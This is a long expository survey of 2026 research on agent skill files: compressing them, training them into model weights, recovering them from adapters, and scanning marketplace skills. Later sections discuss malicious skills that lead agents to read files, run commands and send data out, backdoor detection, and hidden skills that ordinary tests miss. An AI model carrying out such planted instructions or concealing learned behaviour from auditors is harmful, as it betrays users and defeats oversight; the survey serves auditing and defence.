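Developers have good reason to shorten skill files, because the model reads the main text in full every time it uses the skill. But few will spend hundreds of runs testing each sentence before they cut it. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the contents of 90 skill files by type. The model classified only 38.5% of the passages as core rules, the instructions an agent must follow, and most of the rest as background (40.7%) or examples (12.9%).

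### How SkillReducer works

SkillReducer keeps the rules in the main file and moves most other material out of it:

1. It shortens the description that agents use to choose the skill. It removes phrases that a model doesn't need to pick this skill over five similar ones, then tests the result in a real coding agent and restores phrases if necessary.
2. A language model sorts the body into rules, examples, templates and background. The rules stay in the main file, in tighter wording. The rest goes into separate files, with a note on when to open each one. SkillReducer keeps one example per concept and summarises the background.
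3. A model compares the two versions and looks for missing concepts. If it finds any, SkillReducer restores the original text of that type.
4. An agent attempts five tasks, which a model has written for this skill, with each version. If the shortened version scores lower, SkillReducer moves the passages that seem to be needed back into the main file and tests again, at most twice.

Gao and colleagues shortened 600 skills, cutting the main text by 39% on average. The average task score was 0.684 without a skill, 0.722 with the original and 0.742 with the shortened version. After compression, 84 skills (14.0%) did worse. The researchers attribute half of these cases to obsolete skills, which the agent did equally well without, and 17% to noise. The remaining 28, or 4.7% of all the skills, are true compression failures.

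This count may be too low. If an agent does as well with no skill as with the original, but worse with the shortened version, the shortened version is worse than no skill. SkillReducer also used the same tasks to repair the skills and to score them, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

The independent check used SkillsBench, where agents passed all 87 tasks with either the original or the shortened skills. But they also passed 86 tasks with no skill, so the check could hardly have detected any damage from shortening. That result is also hard to reconcile with the 24.3% average that SkillsBench first reported for agents without skills. In a separate comparison on 50 skills, the shortened versions scored 0.909, slightly below the originals at 0.921. Cutting the original files off at the same length as the shortened ones gave 0.791.

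### When an example is the rule

A recurring cause of the true failures was what Gao and colleagues call "example-as-specification". Suppose an invoicing skill tells the agent to use the standard layout, then shows one invoice with the tax on a separate line. Only the example shows that the tax needs its own line. SkillReducer would classify it as an example and move it to another file. Agents in the tests opened such files only about 30% of the time, and an agent that didn't open this one would have to guess the layout.

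The check for missing concepts can't catch this, because it accepts a concept that survives in any of the files. An inspector who read the whole folder would find the requirement and might wrongly assume the agent had seen it too. The outcome could be worse for a skill with several examples, because SkillReducer keeps only the most representative example of each concept and might delete the unusual one that showed how to handle an exception.

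### A rule that no test task needs

Gao and colleagues also warn that their generated tasks can miss a failure that appears later in use. An invented skill for handling refunds in an online shop shows how easily this can happen. The skill has four requirements, and a compressor has deleted the last one:

| Requirement | When it applies | Original | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the order exists | Always | Present | Present |
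| Refund the card that paid | Always | Present | Present |
| Ask a manager first | Refunds over $500 | Present | Present |
| Do not pay a refund | The customer's bank is already reversing the payment | Present | Missing |

The deleted rule stops the shop from paying the customer twice. Suppose it matters only for requests involving a bank reversal, which are one in 200, and a developer tests both versions on five randomly chosen requests. The probability that none of the five involves a bank reversal is 0.995⁵, or about 97.5%. In that case, the deleted rule can't affect the result, and the two versions should score the same apart from chance.

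With 100 test requests, the developer would still miss the case 61% of the time. The developer would need about 600 requests for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and could easily dismiss one extra failure in 600 as noise. A shop with 10,000 refund requests a month would get this case about 50 times.

Comparing the two lists of requirements reveals the deletion without running any tasks, but only if the rule is on the original list. If the skill conveyed the rule only through an example of a refused refund, whoever compiled the list might overlook it, and the shortened skill would then seem complete. The list also can't show whether an agent obeys the listed rules.

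### Evaluation-free SkillZip

Two teams published systems called SkillZip in 2026. The one by Bai, Lin and colleagues, with "evaluation-free" in its subtitle, compresses a skill using a list of requirements and no test tasks. It is meant for skills that agents extend after each failure. In the researchers' tests, such skills grew to about five times their original length in five rounds, partly because the agents kept restating the same rules.

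A language model first extracts the skill's requirements, including when the skill applies, the order of its steps, the inputs its tools need, and any prohibitions with their conditions. It must cite the source passage for each requirement. Passages it can't interpret confidently stay in the file word for word. An optimiser then looks for the shortest version that still covers every requirement. Once the bank-reversal rule is listed as a requirement, the optimiser can't drop it, even if it rarely applies.

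Most of the savings come from removing repetition. Like DreamCoder and Stitch, SkillZip stores a repeated procedure once if that takes less space than the copies. In the paper's sample log entry, two copies of a procedure for validating and repairing output take 94 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A shared version takes 52: 32 for the definition, 17 for the references and 3 for an exception. SkillZip can also state a prohibition once if it applies to every branch of a workflow, but a prohibition that applies to only one branch has to stay in that branch.

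Bai and colleagues tested SkillZip with three models on web search, mathematics and spreadsheet tasks. It shortened the skills by 27.1% to 36.9%, depending on the model. They judged its fidelity by benchmark scores after compression, although SkillZip uses no tasks while compressing. The average score was 0.577 with the compressed skills and 0.570 with the originals, but the compressed skills did worse in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

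These scores are weak evidence that every requirement survived. On the mathematics problems, one model scored 0.392 with the full skill and 0.417 with no skill. Since it did better without the file, its score couldn't show whether a particular rule was still there. Bai and colleagues make clear that the guarantee covers only the requirements that the model extracted.

### Contract-preserving SkillZip

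The other system, described in *SkillZip* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compresses a whole library. It divides each skill into sections with roles such as input, precondition, operation and verifier (a check on the result), then connects them in a graph. The connections record, for example, which input each operation needs and which verifier checks that operation. Together, these details form the skill's "contract".

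Suppose one skill cleans a data file and another builds a summary table from it. Both identify the columns, tidy the headers and check that no rows have disappeared. SkillZip can replace these steps in both skills with one shared part, if three conditions hold:

- The steps take the same kinds of input and give the same kinds of output in both skills.
- Anything else they depend on is either inside the shared part or listed as one of its connections.
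- Every operation that changes something still leads to a verifier.

SkillZip keeps the original text and can expand a shared part back into the sections it replaced. Depending on the task, an agent may receive the part's name, its contract, an outline or the full source.

Tan and colleagues compared several versions of a library of 1,000 skills. The text compressor in the table is a general-purpose program that shortens prompts without using the graph.

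| Version | Compression ratio | Dependencies kept | Operations with a reachable verifier | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed graph | 1.00 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 31.0 |
| Text compression | 3.46 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 25.5 |
| SkillZip without contract checks | 3.78 | 88.9% | 84.6% | 27.8 |
| SkillZip | 3.46 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 33.3 |

At the same compression ratio, SkillZip kept nearly all the recorded structure, while text compression lost more than a third of it. The comparison favours SkillZip because it measures exactly what SkillZip was built to preserve. But the contract checks clearly matter, since removing them saved only a little more space and caused much larger losses.

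The guarantee is structural. Tan and colleagues say it doesn't establish that a verifier is correct or that behaviour missing from the graph survives. When they compared the extracted contracts with human annotations, preconditions and guards were the hardest to extract, and only 79.6% matched exactly. This category would include the bank-reversal rule. Skill files often imply such conditions without stating them.

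Another test shows that a task score may not detect a small loss of conditions. When the researchers removed or replaced 10% of the contract details at random, the score fell from 33.3 to 31.6, which is about the standard deviation between runs (1.5). The system limited the drop by going back to the original text more often. When they corrupted 40% of the details, the score fell to 24.1, so a task score can detect heavy losses.

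### SkillZip Pro: a reason for every deletion

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillZip Pro*, extend the evaluation-free method to a whole skill folder. SkillZip Pro refuses to delete anything without recording one of three justifications:

- The same text still exists, character for character, in another file the agent can reach.
- A merged version covers the original's content words and keeps all its negations and protected details, such as exact values.
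- A language model has judged that the rest of the skill already expresses everything in the passage that could affect a decision.

The model's judgement is the weakest of these, so SkillZip Pro accepts it only for supporting material that contains no prohibition, exemption or output requirement, and logs the model's reason. Two passages can't justify each other's deletion, because then both could disappear. An inspector can use these records to check the deletions one by one without having to find them first.

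On a content-moderation skill in commercial use, SkillZip Pro removed 38% of the text with no loss of quality. A configuration without its protections removed 71% and lowered accuracy by up to 26 percentage points. The extra errors were false positives, in which the agent flagged acceptable content. Removing exemptions while keeping prohibitions would produce such errors, but the result alone can't confirm that this happened. The configurations also removed different amounts of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the justifications.

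The benchmark tests of SkillZip Pro included a cruder method that joined all the files before compressing them. This method kept only 24% of the instruction lines on average. Its score fell from 0.354 to 0.167 on spreadsheet tasks but rose from 0.364 to 0.394 on mathematics, a gain of one correct answer out of 33. Judged by the mathematics score alone, the compression would have seemed harmless.

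Structural measures can also underestimate how well a compressed skill works. Another method rewrote only the main file and lost all the instructions for choosing which other file to open. Bai and colleagues gave it a routing score of zero and described the other files as unreachable in practice. But agents using the compressed skill opened the file they needed 68.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the uncompressed skill.

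### Is the shorter file easier to review?

Task scores and counts of retained conditions don't measure whether a human reviewer understands the shortened file. A shorter file should take less time to read, but compression can make each sentence harder to follow. The evaluation-free *SkillZip* paper prints a mathematics skill before and after compression from 936 to 638 tokens. The original tells the agent not to list rejected candidates in the final answer box. The compressed version says "do not list final", followed by the command for the box, which taken literally forbids listing the answer. The paper describes the output requirements as preserved in meaning. A model may well guess what the instruction means, but a reviewer who had never seen the original would also have to guess.

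Compression can also spread a skill over more files. SkillReducer cut the main text of one marketing skill from 2,543 tokens to 540, but put another 1,613 into three new files. The agent may need only the 540 tokens, but an inspector has to read all 2,153, which is 15% less than before. SkillZip Pro raised the average number of files an agent could reach from 6.3 to 10.3 because it moved shared rules and rarely needed branches into separate files.

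Researchers could measure the effect on reviewers much as NomNom's developers tested function names. They could give some reviewers the original skill and others the shortened one, then ask both groups what the agent should do in particular situations. For the refund skill, the situations would have to include a payment that the bank is already reversing.

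## Skills moved into model weights, and attempts to read them back

When a skill is internalised into a model's weights, an inspector has no text to read, unlike with a shortened skill file. The inspector has to recover the instructions from the weights or infer them from what the model does.

### Why developers internalise skills

An agent usually resends its skill file to the model at every step of a task. In *LatentSkill*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household chores. The model processed about 1,210 tokens per step with a skill in its prompt and 440 without one. Moving the skill into the model's weights avoids this repeated processing and the risk of retrieving the wrong file.

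A skill file also has no effect if the agent never opens it. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,352,057 recorded agent runs and found that only 108,514 (3.2%) loaded a skill and then took at least one further action. Many of the other tasks may not have needed a skill, so this figure doesn't show how often one would have helped.

Liu and colleagues took successful runs in which a skill had guided the agent, deleted the skill's text and the steps that loaded it, and trained models on the remaining actions. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the average quality score from a judging model rose by 54.4%. But the trained model also stopped opening files it still needed, such as descriptions of private interfaces. It called a skill in 13.2% of the tasks that depended on one, compared with 50.0% before training. Adding some runs with their skill files intact restored the rate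 to 52.6% but reduced the quality gain to 42.8%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 54.4% gain to the mixed version, which doesn't match the paper's table.) If a model no longer opens a skill file, correcting the file won't change what the model does.

### SKILL0: withdrawing the text during training

In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let a model practise with skill files and take them away as it improves:

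1. Before training starts, they pair each skill file with a group of test tasks of the kind it covers.
2. The model practises with all the files in its context, and reinforcement learning makes the actions that lead to success more likely.
3. At regular intervals, the system compares the model's success on each group with and without skill text. It drops the files that don't help and ranks the others.
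4. The number of files it may keep falls in equal steps to zero. With six files and four stages, the limits would be six, four, two and none.

A model with three billion weights trained with SKILL0 completed 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78.2% for a similar method that never used skills. SkillRL, which keeps skill text in the prompt, completed 82.4% and used nearly six times as many tokens per step as SKILL0. SKILL0 uses fewer tokens partly because it also stores the agent's history as a compressed image. With a larger model, SKILL0 and SkillRL performed almost equally, at 89.8% and 89.9%.

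SKILL0 can drop a file because the model has absorbed it or because it never helped. An inspector could use the test results from training to tell which happened, since only an absorbed file would have helped at first and then stopped. In *SIRI*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) have the agent write the skills itself, keep those that improve its results in paired runs, and train the useful actions into its weights.

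### Skill-to-LoRA: training on demonstrations

SKILL0 changes the model itself, so its skills have no separate parts that a developer could remove. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Skill-to-LoRA*, keep the model frozen and train one adapter for each skill:

1. A language model reads the skill file and writes requests that would call for the skill.
2. The model answers each request with the whole file in its prompt, showing which steps to take and how to check the result.
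3. Training adjusts the adapter until the model gives similar answers from the request alone.
4. When a task needs the skill, the system loads the adapter and leaves the file's main text out of the prompt.

Each adapter has about six million weights, 0.022% as many as the model. Zhang and Qi tested 21 software-engineering skills on ten tasks each. The agent solved 65 of the 210 tasks with the adapters, 54 with the full skill text and 59 with no skill. It did worse when they loaded a different skill's adapter, or a single adapter trained on all the skills. The adapters' lead over no skill is only six tasks, and Zhang and Qi had picked the skills partly because their text had helped or made no difference in earlier tests.

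The results for single skills suggest that an adapter isn't a faithful copy of its file. Providing a skill for calculating financial risk as text lowered the score from five tasks to one, but providing it as an adapter left the score at five. A skill about bad habits in Python raised the score from three to four as text and lowered it to one as an adapter. Ten tasks are too few to be sure about either case, but reading the files alone would have given no reason to expect these differences.

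### LatentSkill: a network that writes adapters

Training a new adapter for every skill takes time. Yu and colleagues instead trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. It reads a skill file and produces the adapter in one pass.

They trained the hypernetwork in two stages. The first used about 171,000 skill documents collected from GitHub. In half of the exercises, the hypernetwork received a whole document, and the language model had to reproduce it using only the resulting adapter. In the other half, the hypernetwork received only the beginning of a document, and the language model had to complete it. In the second stage, the hypernetwork produced adapters for eight skills, and the language model had to reproduce the actions a stronger model took on tasks using those skills.

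On familiar ALFWorld tasks, the model succeeded 74.3% of the time with the adapters and 52.9% with the same skills in the prompt. In unfamiliar settings, the success rates were 69.4% and 56.0%. The adapters reduced the text the model had to process by about 64%. The researchers supplied the right skill in all these tests, so the results don't account for mistakes in choosing one.

Developers can also change an adapter's strength by multiplying its weights by a number. On the familiar tasks, the success rate was 43.6% at a strength of 0, 74.3% at 0.6 and 22.9% at 1.2. A finding about an adapter therefore applies only at the strength the inspector tested.

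Yu and colleagues see an advantage in storing a skill as an adapter that nobody can read, because skill files can reveal a company's private procedures. The same property makes the skill hard to audit. The adapter also gave some protection against hostile instructions in the prompt. Under one such attack, task success fell to 38.6% with the adapter, compared with 8.6% when the skill was supplied as text.

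### Trying to recover the document

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, tested whether the skill document can be written back from an adapter and its frozen base model. The answer depends heavily on how developers made the adapter, so the researchers compared several kinds:

| Adapter | How it is made | Did training require the model to write the document? |
|---|---|---|
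| Document-fitted | LatentSkill's hypernetwork generates it after learning to store documents | yes |
| Task-tuned | The hypernetwork generates it after further training on agent tasks | only in the earlier stage |
| Recitation | Training makes the model print one document after a trigger | yes |
| Behavioural | Training makes the model answer requests as if it had the document | no |

Skill-to-LoRA's adapters are behavioural in this sense. Swadha and colleagues consider this the most common case in practice.

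To score a recovered document, they first extracted a checklist of key instructions from the original and froze it, so that every method faced the same list. A judging model then marked each instruction as fully present, partly present, missing or contradicted. The score is

coverage = (full + ½ × partial) ÷ all instructions on the list

If a skill has 20 key instructions and the recovered document contains six in full and four in part, the document's coverage is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%, with each partial match counting half. A contradicted instruction scores zero, the same as a missing one, although it would mislead an inspector more. The researchers therefore also measured how much of each recovered document had no support in the original.

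A method can produce a plausible document without getting anything from the adapter. For example, many skill files tell the agent to check its work, so a writer could include this advice without any evidence. As a control, Swadha and colleagues repeated the tests with another skill's adapter. If the score stays the same, the instructions can't have come from the adapter.

### Reading the numbers or running the model

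They compared three ways of producing a document from an adapter. In the first, a network learns to turn the adapter's weights into a short numerical prompt, and a language model learns to write the document from that prompt.

The second looks for words that the weights favour by passing the main directions of the adapter's update through the base model's output layer, which scores every word. It also uses the weights to find similar instructions in a bank of about 209,000 lines from other skill documents. A language model then writes a document from these words and lines.

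The third, the Executing Writer, attaches the adapter to its base model and runs the adapted model. A second small adapter, trained on other skills, makes this model write a skill document. One version uses only the adapter, and another also receives the keywords and retrieved lines.

| Method | Instructions recovered | With another skill's adapter | Content without support in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
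| Copying the most similar training document | 26.9% | not tested | 66% |
| Learned map from weights to text | 22.7% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Keywords and retrieved lines | 22.3% | 1.6% | 54% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% | 39% |
| Executing Writer with keywords and lines | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39% |

The tests used 37 skills that the writers had not seen in training. The learned map did equally well with the wrong adapter, so it was not using the weights. Its score probably came from the keywords and retrieved lines, which its writer also received. The Executing Writer's score fell almost to zero with the wrong adapter, which is strong evidence that its instructions came from the adapter. Seven of the skills had near-copies in the training documents. Without them, copying the most similar document recovered only 15.3%, while the Executing Writer still recovered 37% to 40%.

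These percentages are less certain than the ranking of the methods. A second judging model gave the Executing Writer about 60%, but it tended to accept loose matches, such as "cherry-pick supporting data" for an instruction to avoid cherry-picking. The two judges agreed on only 272 of 485 verdicts, and no person labelled the instructions.

For an audit, the invented content may be a bigger problem than the gaps, because an inspector without the original couldn't tell which passages to discard. About 39% of the passages in the Executing Writer's documents had no support in the original. In one example, the document for a skill for choosing between four animation guides added a tier of requirements and was almost twice as long as the original.

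### How much information gets through

The weights contain enough information to identify a skill. A network trained to match adapters with documents picked the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. This could help an inspector check whether an adapter matches the skill file supplied with it. But the test identifies the skill as a whole, and Swadha and colleagues point out that it doesn't check individual instructions. A file with one important rule deleted might still be the best match.

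Choosing from a list is easier than writing the document. To compare how much each method gets from an adapter, Swadha and colleagues define the "adapter gap":

gap = [log P(document | right adapter) − log P(document | wrong adapter)] ÷ number of tokens

P is the probability the method assigns to the original document. A gap of zero means the right adapter makes no difference. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. Each bit doubles the probability of the document.

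For the learned map, the average negative log-probability was 1.220 per token with the right adapter and 1.221 with a wrong one. The gap is 0.001, so for a 1,000-token document

1,000 × 0.001 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 1.4 bits

The right adapter made the whole document less than three times as probable. For the Executing Writer with keywords, the figures were 0.289 and 3.934, which gives a gap of 3.645 and about 5,260 bits.

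Swadha and colleagues say the learned map passes on "about one bit", even in the best of its five variants, but that variant's gap of 0.006 works out at 8.7 bits. The conclusion hardly changes, because naming one of their 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. The Executing Writer's figure is somewhat inflated, because a wrong adapter steers the writer towards a different document. The right adapter adds about 2,000 bits compared with no adapter.

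The instructions may still be readable from the weights, despite the learned map's failure. The same network learned to use the adapters fully when it had only eight training skills, but it couldn't do this for thousands. A better network might do more. The Executing Writer avoids the problem because the base model already turns the adapter's weights into words.

### Stored text and learned behaviour

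The Executing Writer did best on recitation adapters. On 41 skills from *SkillsBench*, it recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions in prose from the largest adapters, and only 5% to 6% of the prose it wrote lacked support. Putting the recovered documents in the base model's prompt restored 85% to 91% of the improvement that the originals gave.

Even so, one lost detail can make a recovered document useless. In a small test on four *SkillsBench* tasks, an agent with the original skill passed an intrusion-detection task in five of eight attempts. It never passed with a document recovered from the adapter alone, but it passed five times with the version recovered with the other writer. Swadha and colleagues don't report which detail made the difference.

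The writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the prose instructions from behavioural adapters, less than the 8% they recovered when given the wrong adapter. The adapters restored 47% to 58% of the original skill's improvement, but the documents written from them restored none of it. An inspector who relied on those documents would have missed nearly everything the adapters did.

This is partly because the writers were trained only on adapters that contained the text itself, produced by a hypernetwork trained to store documents. A behavioural adapter contains only the text's effects, so a writer has to infer the instructions. Swadha and colleagues also trained a writer on 45 behavioural adapters. It recovered about 7% of the instructions from new ones, compared with 1% when given the wrong adapter, but it mostly memorised its training documents. With only eight test skills, the difference could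 easily be chance.

### An agent that compares two models

Swadha and colleagues tried a method for behavioural adapters that is closer to how a human inspector might work. They gave an agent access to the base and adapted models and had it write a skill from the differences. The agent could play the same ALFWorld game with both models, find the first step where they diverged, and query each for its next action in a chosen situation. It could also test a draft skill on the base model.

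The adapter in this test had learned from 1,477 expert games. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, from about 25% to 81.3% in 134 new games. In the simplest arrangement, the agent worked for one session and never saw whether its draft skill won games. The draft was scored by how often the base model using it chose the same action as the adapted model. In a second arrangement, a stronger model revised the skill over five rounds and saw how many practice games each draft won.

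| What the agent had while writing the skill | Games won with the skill | Share of the adapter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One session with the adapter | 58.1% | 58% |
| One session with an adapter for another task | 52.1% | 48% |
| One session with ten expert games and no adapter | 58.8% | 60% |
| Five rounds with game results and the adapter | 65.3% | 71% |
| Five rounds with game results and no adapter | 67.3% | 75% |

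The share in the last column is the skill's gain over the base model divided by the adapter's gain. For the first row, it is (58.1 − 25.4) ÷ (81.3 − 25.4), or 58%.

The written skills worked well, and people can read them. But the agent did as well without the adapter, so these results don't show that the agent had found out what the adapter learned. Expert play in ALFWorld is mostly sensible housekeeping that a capable model can work out for itself, such as taking a mug to the microwave when the task is to heat it.

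The results by type of game show how misleading such a skill could be as documentation of the adapter. Of the 17 games that required moving two objects, the base model won 24% on its own, 35% to 43% with the skills from the five-round sessions, and none with the adapter. A skill might well include an instruction to go back for the second object. An inspector who took that as a description of the adapter would expect the model to do well with it in these games, but the model lost them all.

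### When the skill really comes from the adapter

The adapter mattered when it had learned something the agent couldn't guess. Swadha and colleagues used an older adapter that converted commands for Docker, a program for running software in containers, into configuration files. The files followed arbitrary conventions, including a fixed project name. The base model got 21.2% of the files exactly right when using skills written from this adapter, and none when using skills written from another adapter. For sorting support tickets by an arbitrary rule, the figures were 87.3% and 64.5%. For calculating fees, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

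The researchers also planted an arbitrary habit in each of two ALFWorld adapters. One typed "inventory" just before its winning move, and the other typed "look" after first picking something up. The agent's skill included the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never included the other adapter's habit. But when the base model used these skills, it both won and followed the rule in only 0.5% of games for "inventory" and 5.3% for "look". Even when a person wrote the rule out plainly, the figures were 3% and 19%.

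For an audit, the 10 correct descriptions matter more than the model's poor compliance. A written skill can document the adapter accurately even if a small model can't follow it, so testing how much of the adapter's performance it restores may undervalue the skill. The opposite happened in the ordinary ALFWorld games, where skills restored much of the performance but described general good play.

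The planted habits were also easy to encounter, because the adapters followed them in more than 85% of games. Comparing two models is still behavioural testing, so the agent could easily miss a rarer difference, such as the bank-reversal rule in the refund example.

### Skills that ordinary requests no longer reach

Behavioural tests can also miss skills that a model still has. Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Remain but Access Fails* that a model can stop showing an internalised skill in response to ordinary requests while still being able to carry it out.

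Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 100 skills in five families, one family after another. Each skill was a procedure, such as a step in processing speech or documents. Given only a user's request, the model had to write out a complete workflow with the right procedures, inputs and connections. Any mistake counted as a failure.

When training moved from the second family to the third, success on the second family fell to zero within ten training steps. At one such point, the model failed all 408 test requests. When the researchers added the exact name of the required procedure to each request, without changing the model, it solved 69.85% of them.

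They repeated the test with three ways of training the skills:

| Training method | Success right after learning | Success with the name, when ordinary requests first scored zero | Success with the name after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked examples | 77.5% | 77.0% | 58.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.3% | 84.1% | 57.6% |
| SKILL0's method | 84.1% | 77.7% | 0.0% |

Access failed first, and the model later lost the ability to carry out the procedures, all within 20 training steps.

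The name is part of the correct answer, so it isn't a neutral reminder and might give too much away. To check this, Qiu and colleagues supplied the same names to the original model, before any skill training. That model selected the right procedures for 92.65% of the requests but got none of the workflows completely right, so the recovered success must have depended on what the later model had learned.

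Suppose a developer trains a new refund skill into a model, and a tester checks whether the old one is gone by sending hundreds of ordinary refund requests. Even if the old procedure never appears, the model may still carry it out when a later request contains its internal name. The tester couldn't discover this by sending more ordinary requests, and would have to know the name or find other wording that brings the skill back. Qiu and colleagues studied accidental forgetting and tried only exact names, so it isn't known how often other wording would have the same effect.

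To address this, they train a separate adapter for each family and freeze it. A simple text classifier chooses the adapter for each request. After training on all five families, this system solved 65.95% of the requests on average, and the classifier chose the right adapter 93.38% of the time. The design should also make audits easier, because later training can't change a frozen adapter, and the inspector can test the classifier separately. Each adapter still contains 9 to 40 skills, so a skill within it could in principle be unreachable.

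### Testing what the weights have absorbed

An inspector would need a different kind of test to find a skill that behaviour doesn't reveal. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) uses a small adapter to measure what a model has absorbed, as distinct from how it behaves. If a model has already absorbed something, training it towards the same thing should need only a small change in its weights, in a direction in which they are already biased.

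They applied this to image classifiers with backdoors. An attacker adds a mark, such as a small patch, to some training images and labels them all as one class. The trained classifier works normally on clean images but assigns any image with the mark to that class. An auditor who doesn't know about the mark would see nothing wrong in ordinary tests.

Arazzi and Nocera train a small adapter towards each class in turn and calculate

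suspicion = alignment with the existing weights − size of the change

after putting both measurements on a common scale. The class with the highest score is the most likely target. When the attacker had altered 20% of the training images, this method identified the target 86.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the best of three rival methods.

The system worked much less well when the backdoor was faint. With 1% of the images altered, it flagged about three of the ten classes, and these included the real target only 42% of the time, compared with about 30% for three classes chosen at random.

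A similar test might detect a skill that ordinary requests no longer trigger, since a model that still has the skill should need little training to show it again. But Arazzi and Nocera didn't test language models. These have no equivalent of an image classifier's short list of classes, so an auditor would first have to guess which skill to look for.

Swadha and colleagues also looked inside the model for the ALFWorld habits they had planted. Converting the adapter's weights directly into words didn't single out the habits, because nearly every game command scored highly somewhere. Comparing the internal activity of the base and adapted models during play was more specific. For the adapter that typed "inventory", that word ranked first in one layer, while for the other two adapters it ranked 447th and 5,113th. However, they chose the layer after seeing the results and knew which word to look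 for.

Another approach is to have the model describe its own training. Simply asking the adapted model to write a skill for its own task didn't work in ALFWorld. The base model won only 14.9% of games with that skill, fewer than with no skill. In Diff Interpretation Tuning, developers train an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model report how it has changed. Swadha and colleagues tried a public version on a small scale, and it named the hidden topic of the training in 11 of 12 cases. An inspector who knew the topic was "refunds" would know where to look, but not the conditions under which the model will pay a refund.

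## Auditing installed skills one by one and in combination

Skill files can be read, unlike skills stored in a model's weights. Public marketplaces, where users download skills written by strangers, have these files inspected on a large scale. One marketplace, SkillsMP, has over four million skill files, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026). That is too many for people to read, so programs do most of the checking.

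An admission check on a self-written skill mainly tests whether the skill improves the agent's work, while a marketplace audit tests whether a skill is safe to install. An installed skill can lead the agent to read files, run commands and send data over the network, with whatever permissions the user has given the agent.

### Scanning 31,132 skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, carried out an early large survey. In December 2025, they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces. They removed duplicates, very short files, skills in other languages than English and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their scanner, SkillScan, works in three stages:

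1. A rule-based program searches the instructions and scripts for risky patterns, such as access to stored passwords.
2. A set of language classifiers looks for problems that fixed rules miss, such as invisible text.
3. If either stage finds something, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the whole skill and decides whether it has a vulnerability. The model needs a confidence of at least 0.6 to confirm a finding and 0.8 to overrule the rule-based program.

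The first two stages picked out 12,847 skills. The third confirmed 8,126 of them, or 26.1% of the whole collection.

To measure SkillScan's accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 skills not used in its development, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each. They found vulnerabilities in 63, of which SkillScan caught 52, a recall of 82.5%. It flagged 60 skills in total, so its precision was 86.7%. The rules alone had a higher recall (91.2%) but a lower precision (71.4%). The labels are somewhat uncertain, since the two researchers disagreed about 34 of the 200 skills before discussing them.

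SkillScan flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of skills with instructions only, so the rate was about 1.7 times as high for skills with scripts. Liu and colleagues describe these skills as 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but 2.12 is the odds ratio. The odds are the share of skills with a vulnerability divided by the share without one (40.6 ÷ 59.4 = 0.68 with scripts and 24.2 ÷ 75.8 = 0.32 without). Skills of more than 500 lines had almost the same odds ratio (2.14), and the study compared one factor at a time, so part of the apparent effect of scripts may come from size.

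A user who avoided skills with scripts would still encounter most of the skills that SkillScan flagged. About four-fifths of the flagged skills contain only instructions, because nearly nine in ten of all skills do.

### Vulnerability and malice

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) calls a skill vulnerable if its author acted in good faith but left a weakness that could lead to harm, and malicious if the author deliberately included harmful instructions or code. For example, a skill that always installs the newest version of a package is vulnerable, because someone might later tamper with that package.

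The 26.1% includes both kinds. Almost half of these, 12.8% of all skills, had only low-severity problems, such as asking for more permissions than necessary. Another 8.1% had medium-severity problems, and 5.2% had high-severity ones, which Liu and colleagues consider a strong sign of malice. But when they reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand, only 23 showed clear signs of malicious intent.

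The count also depends on how a vulnerability is defined. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills, and had three analysts check every finding. The analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 findings, far fewer than one for every four skills scanned. Popular repositories may be safer than average, but the stricter standard of proof probably explains part of the difference.

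Confirmed malice is much rarer than vulnerability. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills, found 4,287 suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious by observing their behaviour, or about one in 600. Even these labels are open to dispute. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills and classified only 95 as malicious, using this scheme:

| Author's apparent intent | The skill can cause harm | No harm found |
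|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

An auditor has to infer the author's intent, because the same action can be innocent in one skill and malicious in another. A security-testing tool, for example, has to look for exposed passwords. SkillScan flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, but about two-thirds of the 60 flagged ones that Liu and colleagues reviewed behaved like legitimate tools. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) finds that a warning from SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, often indicates how much damage a skill could do, not that the skill is abusive.

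Because malicious skills are so rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors, and the best overall missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. At these rates, the detector would catch about 149 and also flag about 6,290 harmless skills, so only about one warning in 43 would be right. The true proportion of malicious skills may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher before most warnings were right.

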